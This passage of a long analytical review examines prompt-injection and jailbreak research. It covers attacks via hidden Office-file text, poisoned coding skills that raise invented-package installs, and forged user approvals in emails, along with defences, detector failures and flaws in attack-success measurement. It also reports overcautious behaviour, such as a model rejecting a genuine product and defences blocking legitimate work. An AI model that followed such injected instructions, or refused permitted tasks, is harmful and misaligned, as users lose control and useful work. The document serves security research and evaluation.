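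Perfect resistance in such a test can come with a loss of quality. In an additional test about agent software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised against the genuine agent system OpenClaw in eight of ten cases when there was no attack. Chen and colleagues count this as a separate failure, because a model could avoid ever recommending the attacker's product by distrusting every product.

### False figures and missing facts

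An attacker can introduce wrong details without injecting an instruction. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) studied Office files in which the text extracted for the model differs from what a person sees on the screen. In one attack, a spreadsheet displayed one budget total while the model received another. Li tried this ten times on each of four chat assistants and four coding agents, and counted a success when the answer adopted the attacker's version without mentioning a discrepancy. The attack succeeded at least nine times on every system except one coding agent. An ASR defined as "performed the injected task" can't measure this attack, because there is no injected task.

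The same mismatch can cause omissions. Li found 12 places in Office files where a person can see content that at least one widely used extraction program drops. A condition written in one of those places may never reach the model, so the model can't include it in a summary.

Omissions are hard to measure because the output contains no false statement to check. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) changes one fact in the source and measures how much this changes the probability that a model assigns to the existing summary. The effect should be larger if the summary includes that fact. On Falcon-7B, the method ranked a covered fact above an omitted one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help to compare large groups of summaries, but it is too unreliable to determine whether a single summary left something out. The method also can't establish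 whether an attacker caused the omission.

Coarser measures may miss an omission. Keuper, for example, reported a small effect on the summaries in paper reviews, but measured it by comparing embeddings, which represent a text's overall meaning as a list of numbers. A summary that leaves out one important limitation can have nearly the same embedding as one that includes it.

### A general rise in errors

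An attacker may not care which mistakes a model makes, as long as it makes more of them. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that write code, which sometimes name software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these names and wait for someone to install it.

The researchers added harmless-looking general guidance to a coding skill, without naming a package or asking for anything malicious. On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the share of responses with at least one invented package rose from 3.5% with an ordinary skill to 57.8% with the added guidance, but only to 8.3% with a version rewritten to sound more natural. Ten computer science students reviewed the skills without knowing which was which. Five would have enabled the stronger version, and all ten would have enabled the natural-sounding one. In this case, the attack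 lost much of its effect when it became harder to notice.

The natural-sounding version had a larger effect in three coding agents, which installed invented packages in 28–43% of cases, compared with 1–3% with the ordinary skill. The agent tests used different task set-ups, so the larger effect may not be due to the agents themselves. In both settings, the attack works only if the user installs the skill, which gives the guidance more authority than text on a web page would have.

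### Attack or ordinary variation?

Even without an attacker, models get details wrong and leave things out. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) treats uneven coverage, misleading emphasis and altered sentiment as ordinary faults of model-written summaries, and proposes prompts to reduce them. If an attack only ever adds errors, the share of bad outputs under attack that would have been bad anyway is

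error rate without the attack ÷ error rate with the attack.

For the stronger skill on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this gives 3.5 ÷ 57.8, or about 6%, so nearly all the responses with invented packages were due to the attack. For the natural-sounding version, it is about 43%. Nemotron-3-Nano invented packages in 37.2% of responses with the ordinary skill and 38.9% with the natural-sounding one, which gives about 96%. A developer who found an invented package in that model's output would have almost no reason to suspect the skill. The difference is only 1.7 percentage points and may be due to chance. Across four models and four sets of coding questions, the natural-sounding version raised the rate in 14 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other two.

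Specific wrong details are easier to trace to an attack, because a model seldom makes the exact mistake an attacker requested unprompted. But some NTBench targets are mistakes that models might make anyway, such as giving only half of a two-part answer. The single run without an attack doesn't fully rule these out. If a model makes such a mistake in a share *p* of its runs, independently each time, an attack with no effect would still count as successful with probability *p*(1 − *p*), the chance that the mistake appears in the attacked run but not in the clean one.

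Single attempts to make Gemini 3.7 Flash give an incorrect answer in the text tasks succeeded 3.7% of the time. A *p* of about 4% would produce that rate even if the attack had no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 15.9% would require a *p* of about 20% for the exact mistakes the attacker wanted, which is implausible. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 27.1% can't be explained this way, because *p*(1 − *p*) never exceeds 25%. The evidence that these attacks cause wrong details is therefore strong for several models and weaker for Gemini.

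The broader claim that subtle attacks succeed more often has less support. It holds for the wrong details in NTBench, subject to the doubts about tailoring, but Hsu and colleagues found that the less noticeable version of their attack was usually weaker. "Subtle" also means different things in the two studies. In NTBench, the requested change to the answer is small but the instruction may be quite conspicuous, while the natural-sounding skill hides the instruction itself.

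## Do defences tested on simple tasks protect agents?

Developers can choose from dozens of published defences to protect an agent, but researchers tested many of them on labelling tasks, chat requests or simple agent tasks. In a harder setting, a defence may stop fewer attacks, or may stop them only by keeping the system from doing its job.

### Checking that the answer is valid

One defence rejects any reply that isn't on the list of valid answers, so it works only when the output is a label. Liu and colleagues tested it on GPT-4 against their strongest attack. It missed 15–17% of attacks when the target task was one of the five label tasks, and all of them when it was summarisation or grammar correction.

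Even on classification tasks, the check failed against the attacks that matter most. It missed only about 2% of attacks when the injected task differed from the target task. When the two were the same kind of task and the attacker only wanted the wrong label, it missed about 96%, because "not spam" is a valid answer whether or not it is correct. The average miss rate looks low because six of the seven injected tasks differed from the target task, but a spammer would use the one that matched it.

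Liu and colleagues also tested a check that does not use the model's answer to the user's task. It gives the model the data along with an instruction to repeat a secret key. If the reply omits the key, the model has probably followed an injection in the data instead. This check carried over to free text, missing 3% of attacks on summarisation and 12% on grammar correction. But it did worse against some simpler attacks, missing up to 40% on summarisation and 86% on grammar correction. The check missed those attacks because they were too weak to override the instruction about the key, but they could still divert the model from the user's task.

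Other defences change the prompt or the data, which can damage the application. With no attack present, all five that Liu and colleagues tried lowered GPT-4's summarisation score from 0.38 to between 0.22 and 0.24, while scores on most label tasks fell little. In some cases the model summarised the defence's own instructions along with the text. Marking off the data reduced the grammar correction score from 0.48 to zero, so although attacks on that task succeeded less often, the application no longer worked by this measure.

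### From classic tasks to real applications

Cui and colleagues compared defences on their seven classic tasks and 30 real applications, using Llama 3 8B and 37 injected tasks. On average, the defences cut attack success from 14.93% to 4.13% on the classic tasks and from 33.36% to 14.72% on the applications, a smaller proportional drop.

| Defence | Classic tasks | Real applications |
|---|---|---|
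| None | 14.93% | 33.36% |
| Paraphrasing the input | 10.24% | 26.10% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 8.18% | 28.10% |
| Marking outside text | 4.23% | 23.56% |
| SecAlign (trains the model to prefer the user's instruction) | 0.39% | 10.18% |
| StruQ (trains the model to answer only a separate instruction field) | 1.16% | 0.30% |
| Encoding outside text | 0.20% | 0.05% |

Marking outside text stopped 72% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on classic tasks, but only 29% of those on applications. Cui and colleagues again attribute the difference to the applications' lack of a clear purpose. StruQ worked slightly better on applications than on classic tasks, so not every defence weakens.

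Encoding the outside text gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but it also made the applications useless. Encoding clearly marks the text so that the model doesn't mistake it for an instruction from the user. But Llama 3 often failed to decode the text, so it couldn't follow the attacker's instruction or read the user's document, and it gave meaningless replies. Cui and colleagues scored these defences by ASR, which can be low because an application is protected or because it is broken.

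How well a defence works also depends on the model. The warning reduced overall attack success from 29.87% to 24.33% on Llama 3, but from 19.25% to 6.25% on GPT-4o-mini. A developer who changes models can't assume that a defence will work equally well, even if the task stays the same.

### Detectors that read the text

A detector is a separate model that screens text before the main model acts on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared three detectors: Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, and a general Llama model asked to act as a judge. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for agents. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the detectors flagged.

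| Text | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Injections in an agent's tool results | not applicable | not applicable | 21.5% |
| Harmless text | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

Llama Guard, which was trained to catch openly harmful requests, caught almost all of them but only about a quarter of indirect injections. Neither it nor Prompt Guard 2 can take in descriptions of an agent's tools, so Fomin couldn't test them on tool results. The judge's low score depends partly on its prompt. With four other versions of the prompt, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

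Standard tests can hide this weakness. Fomin trained new detectors on a model's internal activity, using 18 collections of prompts. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing. One detector scored 0.996 on new examples from the collections it had trained on. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on that one, the score fell to 0.912. The detector also flagged about 17% of ordinary office emails when it hadn't trained on the email collection, compared with under 1% when it had.

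Many of the collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can do well by learning what each collection looks like. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify the source collection 96.6% of the time. But removing the most suspicious features barely changed the detector's score, so these shortcuts may not be the main cause of the drop.

Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors on agents that could use a command line, choosing attacks and tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence and about 44% of the time when Llama Guard or the similar Qwen Guard screened what the agent read. Developers built both mainly to screen conversations for unsafe content, but an instruction to change a configuration file contains nothing offensive or obviously dangerous.

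A written warning, repeated after every tool result, worked much better and cut the rate to 14.3%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers tested the warning on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models. The warning raised completion of the user's tasks by 42 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 17 on Gemma 3 12B.

These tests used fixed attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence could improve them. Wang and colleagues surveyed 78 papers on prompt injection and found that 14 of the 37 attack papers used automated optimisation, while most tests of defences still relied on handwritten templates. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

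### When the same request can be right or wrong

Some attacks contain no suspicious wording, so better training data can't solve the whole problem. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) created 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in a single clause. In one pair, the first email claims that company policy has already authorised the user's email assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second says that an automated reply would be fine. Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 distinguished the authority-claiming emails from the neutral ones with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

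These scores show that a detector needs the user's request as well as the email to judge whether a reply is right. The assistant should reply to both versions if the user asked it to confirm receipt, and to neither if the user wanted a summary. The scores don't estimate how many real attacks the detectors would miss, because the researchers wrote the emails without the phrases that detectors look for.

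Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the emails to two assistants, Llama 3.3 70B and the version of Meta SecAlign built on it, and recorded how often each sent a reply.

| Model | Summary requested: neutral email | Summary requested: claims authority | Reply requested: neutral email | Reply requested: claims authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

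When the user wanted only a summary, the correct reply rate was 0%. The false claim of authority raised the reply rate by only three or four percentage points, so most of the unwanted replies had little to do with that claim. Both models were bad at keeping to the user's request, and the one trained against injections was worse.

That result seems to conflict with the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, in which attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time against the same Llama model and 7.8% against Meta SecAlign. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of this. Nguyen and colleagues' attacks asked for actions unrelated to the user's task, such as creating an administrator account, whereas sending replies is part of an email assistant's job. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that Meta SecAlign resisted unrelated instructions but often gave a slightly wrong answer when an injection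 asked for one. Meta SecAlign may also use tools more readily.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also let another model revise the emails after each failure, with up to 15 tries in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios with the revised emails, compared with 0.67% with the originals. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. Sonnet 4.6 identified one original email as an injection, but treated a forged approval quoted in a revised version as the user's own.

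They argue that no fixed policy can solve this problem completely. Suppose an email says that the department head has approved a refund, and the agent can't check. If it acts on such emails with probability *q*, then

P(blocks a genuine request) = 1 − *q*, and P(carries out a forged one) = *q*.

If genuine and forged requests look identical, an agent that acts on 90% of them blocks 10% of the genuine ones and carries out 90% of the forged ones. Changing that rate, *q*, only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. The argument doesn't apply when the agent can tell the requests apart by verifying the sender, checking a company database or asking the user, so its practical importance depends on how often such checks are available. The "always" in the paper's title is too strong, because the proof doesn't show that identical cases will always exist.

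More context did help in a test without an attacker. A user delegated some kinds of request to the agent, and a colleague then made a request of a kind the user had not delegated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no earlier examples, and 7.0% when it had already handled some permitted ones. The improvement was smaller for GPT-5.4 (36.2% to 24.5%) and Gemini 3 Pro (32.2% to 24.2%).

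### Limiting what the agent can do

Some defences restrict the agent's actions instead of judging text. An assistant with no email tool can't send email, however persuasive the injection. Before the agent starts work, Tool Filter chooses the tools the task will need and removes the rest. Progent sets permissions for each tool and updates them as the work proceeds. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, then controls where that data can go.

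These defences don't have to recognise an attack, so new wording shouldn't defeat them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL had a near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo while the agent still completed many of the tasks. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill from a file can decide at the start to read the file and then send the money.

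Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of defence research in general. They found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook context-dependent tasks, in which the user authorises the agent to decide what to do based on what it finds. For example, a user may ask an agent to set up a program by following its configuration file. A defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction in outside data would prevent it from completing this task, but can still score well on benchmarks that leave such tasks out.

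AgentDyn tests this with 60 tasks. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and every task requires replanning. Each also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The table shows results for GPT-4o, except in the last row, where Meta SecAlign is the agent.

| Defence | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack | ASR |
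|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Marking outside text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (initial plan with later checks) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
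| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but limited the agent's usefulness, because its fixed program couldn't respond to anything the agent learned during the task. Tool Filter often removed tools that seemed unnecessary at the start but became essential later. Progent made mistakes when assigning permissions across the larger set of tools, and these accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

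PIGuard and ProtectAI failed for a different reason. They couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Prompt Guard 2 didn't disrupt the agent's work when there was no attack. But when it detected an injection, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the user needed. It also missed enough attacks that the attack success rate was still 27.2%. Removing only the malicious part would do less damage, but Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 41 defence papers describe defences that work at that level of detail.

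Meta SecAlign had the best balance of any defence in the table, but its ASR was more than four times its 1.9% on AgentDojo, so the result on simpler tasks overstated its protection here. The comparison with plain Llama 3.3 70B is less informative because that model completed only 10% of the users' tasks without an attack. Its ASR was 11.9%, but many attacks may have failed because it was a poor agent.

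AgentDyn doesn't show that restrictions are useless in practice. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, which are the hardest case for a defence that plans in advance. An agent that performs the same few routines every day might complete almost as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, but nobody has measured how much real work is like that. The researchers also told agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because they often stopped to do so. A real system could ask the user whether to allow a blocked action. However, the attacks were all based on one fixed template, so a determined attacker might succeed more often against the defences that still let the agent do its tasks.

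How well restrictions work also depends on how finely the tools divide an agent's powers. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to agents that do everything through a command line. Neither defence measurably reduced attack success on any of five models, probably because many of the attacks used the same kind of command as the user's task. For example, an agent with permission to edit a project's files can also add a dangerous package to one of them. Progent also reduced task completion, from 54.0% to 17.0% on GPT-4o-mini and from 71.5% to 25.5% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which left out much of the original CaMeL.

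Even a precise permission can be misused. An agent that may pay bills can still pay a forged one, and blocking all payments to accounts found in documents would stop the fraud but also the legitimate payments the user wanted. Restrictions can also make an agent slower and more expensive to run. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that those that controlled an agent's actions often made it up to three times as expensive to run, or refused so early that it couldn't do complex tasks.

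A limit stated by the user can reduce unapproved actions with little loss of authorised work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorised one, such as creating a ticket, but the other required an unapproved message to an outside contact. Without a rule against it, GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two, and all three still completed nearly all the authorised work. However, none of the threads contained a deliberate attack, and the user had to know in advance which action to restrict.

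## How reliable are reported attack success rates?

Two studies can attack the same model in the same setting and report very different attack success rates (ASRs) because they allow different numbers of attempts, use different requests or grade the results differently. A gap between chat and agent ASRs may therefore come from how the studies measured them rather than from the setting.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. To illustrate the first condition, they imagine a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Both figures could be accurate, but they wouldn't show that the new treatment was better.

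### One attempt or the best of many

In jailbreak studies, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, not the share of attempts that succeeded. A researcher can therefore raise it by allowing more attempts per request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 392 attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

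A 2023 paper reported 89% success against Llama 2 13B Chat for a method that varies how randomly the model picks its words, compared with 31% for GCG. But the first method drew 392 replies to each request and kept the one a scoring model rated highest, while GCG got a single reply. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all the randomness settings. More random settings mainly made the replies more varied, which helps an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts.

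They also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests with no jailbreak added, 50 times each, using highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks had reported 88% for the best method on that model, also with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent effect of those jailbreaks may have come from asking 50 times.

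Success rates in agent tests also depend on how successes are counted. For the universal TAP attacks on GPT-5, a paper could report either the 4.7% of runs that succeeded or the 30% of task pairs on which at least one run succeeded. NTBench counts a case as a success if any of three attacks works, so its rates would look too high beside those of a test that tried one attack per case.

### "Harmful" requests that are harmless

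Reported success rates can also include requests that models answer without a jailbreak. In the comparison of 17 jailbreaks, models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 unmodified requests on the first attempt, and 80–94% in some categories. The requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asks how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable reading of those policies.

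Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly acceptable requests. The original study had presented a success rate above 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's ban on political uses.

Harmless requests in a test set can distort a comparison between settings. Suppose an attack works on 20% of harmful requests, both in chat and with agents. If 30% of the chat requests are harmless and the model always answers them, the measured success rate in chat will be 44% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20). If the agent test contains only harmful tasks, its measured rate will be 20%, and the attack will appear less than half as effective against agents.

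### Three graders on one benchmark

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much such choices matter within a single benchmark. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 harmful requests, and graded the replies in three ways. A keyword search counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences scored how risky each reply was. Qwen3-30B used the StrongREJECT instructions to judge whether each reply was specific and convincing. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

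| Attack | Keyword search | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting by another model) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks when graded by the keyword search or the classifier, and the lowest when graded by the Qwen3 judge. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal and no help. The classifier was more lenient than the judge on translation but stricter on fiction and persuasion, so one grader being stricter overall doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

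The study can't establish which grader was right, because it has no independent human labels for the replies. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasion attacks that it later graded, which may have biased its grades in their favour. Vicuna was the most vulnerable model under all three graders, so the choice of grader didn't change every conclusion.

Changing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, rewriting the request succeeded 64% of the time and the fictional scenario 32%. The researchers then allowed the fictional scenario five replies per request instead of one, and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one. The fictional scenario's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. Running fewer searches gave rewriting both fewer replies and fewer starting points, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

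In another test, the researchers sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 100 times. With one reply per request, the success rate had been 0% according to all three graders. With 100 replies, it was 100% according to the keyword search, 80% according to the classifier, 50% according to the Qwen3 judge, and about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading. Repeated asking therefore seems to get harmful answers from a model that refuses at first, but much less often than the keyword search suggests.

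More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 50 failed attempts about 39.5% of the time. A judge that is accurate on single replies can therefore be very inaccurate in a test that counts an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds.

### An LLM judge against a state check

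Researchers can measure a judge's errors on agent benchmarks because a program can check what the agent did. Hofer and colleagues compared AgentDojo's state checks with the verdicts of GPT-5-mini, the judge that guided their automated search for attacks. On GPT-5, the judge identified every successful attack (100% recall), but only 29.4% of the attacks it marked as successful had succeeded (its precision). Its overall accuracy was 85.9%.

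These figures imply that a paper relying on the judge would have reported an ASR of 20% instead of 6%. In 1,000 runs, an accuracy of 85.9% means 141 errors. The judge missed no real successes, so all 141 were failed attacks that it counted as successes. Only 29.4% of its reported successes were real, so these errors make up the other 70.6%. The judge therefore reported about 200 successes (141 ÷ 0.706), of which the state check confirmed 59.

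The same calculation for Qwen3-4B gives a very different pattern of errors:

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Precision | 29.4% | 52.3% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate reported by the judge | 20% | 98% |
| Success rate from the state check | 6% | 51% |
| Failed attacks that the judge passed | 15% | 97% |

On Qwen3-4B, the judge labeled nearly every attack a success. Its seemingly respectable accuracy on GPT-5 is weak evidence that it is reliable, because attacks rarely succeeded there and a judge that always answered "failed" would have been 94% accurate.

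The judge and the state check disagreed partly because the judge read only the agent's first response and scored whether the agent appeared to intend to follow the attacker, while the state check required the finished action. A judge with more information can do much better. In *SynChain* (2026), a judge that read the full record of each run agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 runs, and in the other four it reported a success that the reviewers rejected. The agents and attacks differed from those in AgentDojo, so the extra information may not explain the whole improvement.

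### Correcting a reported rate

If researchers know a judge's precision and recall, they can estimate the true rate:

true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall.

Multiplying by precision removes the false successes, and dividing by recall adds back the real ones the judge missed. For GPT-5, this gives 20% × 0.294 ÷ 1, or about 6%.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on the same 596 replies to harmful requests. The published figures imply that the human raters considered about 45% of the replies harmful. The reported rates in the table are also inferred from those figures.

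| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the ASR for the same replies ranged from 3% to 53%. Gao recommends reporting the ASR multiplied by the judge's precision. That works well for the classifier, which misses few harmful replies, but it can't correct the rates from the other three judges, which mainly err by missing them. All three are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger judges may do better. Specialised safety judges also disagree: in *MultiBreak* (2026), the rates from two newer ones differed by about 30% on each of two models.

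False successes can also affect which attack looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined an attack that makes up to 10,000 small random changes to a request and keeps any reply that a judge flags. In one comparison, this attack appeared strongest, but it was the weakest once success rates were multiplied by the judge's precision. Using 6,642 human labels, the study concludes that judges do little better than chance. However, people labelled only replies that a first judge had flagged as harmful, so the result applies to a harder set of replies than a normal test would contain and provides little evidence about recall.

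Dividing by recall is unreliable when recall is low. Gao's estimate for Qwen2.5-3B rests on only 16 correctly flagged replies. If its recall on new replies were 4% instead of 5.9%, the corrected rate should be about 50% higher. If a judge reports no successes, the formula gives zero regardless of the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge with roughly 20% recall that evaluates deployed transaction agents. A reported rate of 0% from such a judge doesn't limit how high the true rate could be.

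The formula also fails when the precision comes from a different setting, because precision depends on how often attacks succeed. A judge that catches every success but also labels 15% of failures as successes has a precision of about 30% when 6% of attacks succeed, and 87% when half succeed. If researchers measured the judge's precision on an easily broken chatbot and used that figure for a resistant agent, they would greatly overestimate the agent's true ASR.

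*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that avoids this problem. It replaces precision with specificity, the share of failed attacks that the judge correctly calls failures:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1).

For GPT-5, this is (0.20 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.85 − 1), which again gives about 6%. Specificity doesn't depend on how many attacks succeed, but it can vary between models. Hofer and colleagues' judge had a specificity of 85% on GPT-5 and only about 3% on Qwen3-4B. Using the Qwen3-4B figure to correct the GPT-5 rate would give a negative success rate.

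Smaller differences in a judge's errors can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems, each broken by 50% of attacks, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge could still report success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. On the first, it would catch 76% of successes and wrongly count 16% of failures as successes; on the second, those rates would be 90% and 30%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case outside security, where a correction that used the same judge error rates for two models confidently identified the wrong one as more accurate on a set of biology questions.

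### Graders for labels, text and actions

Each kind of output has a usual grader, and each grader tends to make its own kind of mistake.

| Output | Usual grader | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Exact match | Counts labels that the model would have given without the attack |
| Free text | LLM judge or human raters | Passes useless replies or misses harmful ones, at rates that vary by model and attack |
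| Action | State check | Misses attempts that were incomplete or slightly wrong |

When a model's output is a label, exact matching almost always scores it correctly, but free text has no equally simple check. Even human raters need a definition of success, and definitions differ. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, raters counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. Raters who required working instructions would have reported a lower attack success rate.

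State checks record precisely what an agent did, but they can be too strict about what counts as a successful attack. *Render Before Reading* points out that AgentDojo's strict check treats an agent as having resisted the attack if it obeys the attacker but sends the money to the wrong account. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of injection research that four of the five benchmarks they examined understate attack success for this kind of reason.

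Scoring programs can also overcount successful attacks. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark that recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. On the same 258 attacked runs, this rule gave an ASR of 21.7%, while a rule that also checked the details of each tool call gave 1.2%. The benchmark also counted 39 of its 43 attack texts as attempts even though they never reached the agent. One model's ASR fell from a previously reported 62.8% to 0% in the corrected test. Shaw audited only one benchmark, so these figures don't show how common such errors are.

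The set-up around the grader can have a similar effect. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a tool controlled by the attacker, but it also adds those tools to the agent's selection. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) let the agent choose its own tools, and the ASR on GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The paper also revised AgentDojo, where some attack texts overwrote information the user's task required, such as the amount on a bill. Other tasks failed the agent for sending an extra message along with the correct one. The revisions raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Part of that increase comes from a change in the definition of utility, which AgentDojo's designers meant to exclude harmful side effects.

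Careful checks can avoid many of these errors. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) sets separate conditions for each case, such as a particular recipient or a limit on an amount, and checks the record of tool calls against them. Its scores agreed with human reviewers in 97.2% of judgments.

### When the grader changes with the setting

Comparisons between text and actions usually use a different grader for each, which alone can make a result seem not to carry over. For the same GPT-5 runs, the attack success rate was 20% according to the LLM judge and 6% according to the state check. If one study had used the judge for a chatbot and another the state check for an agent, readers could have mistaken this gap for evidence that agents are safer.

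A change of grader can also hide a real difference in success rates. Suppose attacks succeed on 40% of text tasks and 20% of agent tasks. If the judge used on the text tasks misses half the successes and makes no other errors, the measured rate there will be 20%. An accurate state check will also give 20% for the agent tasks, so the finding will seem to carry over perfectly.

The same problem affects Hofer and colleagues' comparison of the 45.2% success rate on Qwen3-4B with the rates above 80% in jailbreak papers. The 45.2% comes from a state check, while the jailbreak rates often come from judges. Their own judge put success on Qwen3-4B at about 98%, which would make the agent look at least as easy to attack as the chatbots. This doesn't show that the two settings are equally vulnerable, because judging an agent's first response isn't equivalent to judging a finished chat reply. But the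 gap between 45% and 80% is only weak evidence that agents are harder to attack.

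## What experiment would settle the question?

A fair test would vary only the kind of output the model has to produce, keeping the documents, the attacker's goals, the models and the definition of success the same. No published study appears to do this, but existing work provides most of what the test would need.

### One decision, five kinds of output

The experiment would give every system the same decision, because researchers can't usefully compare the rates of different outcomes such as "positive" labels, slanted summaries and wrong purchases. Suppose a user wants a kettle that doesn't leak. The model reads a product page where a buyer complains of leaks and an attacker has added an instruction to treat the kettle as suitable. For every system, the correct answer is that the kettle is unsuitable, and the attacker wants the model to say it is suitable.

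| Format | What the model must produce | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Suitable" or "unsuitable" | The label is "suitable" |
| Label with reasons | A short explanation, then the label | The label is "suitable" |
| Free text | A paragraph of advice | The advice is to buy the kettle |
| One tool call | A call that either orders the kettle or rejects it | The call orders the kettle |
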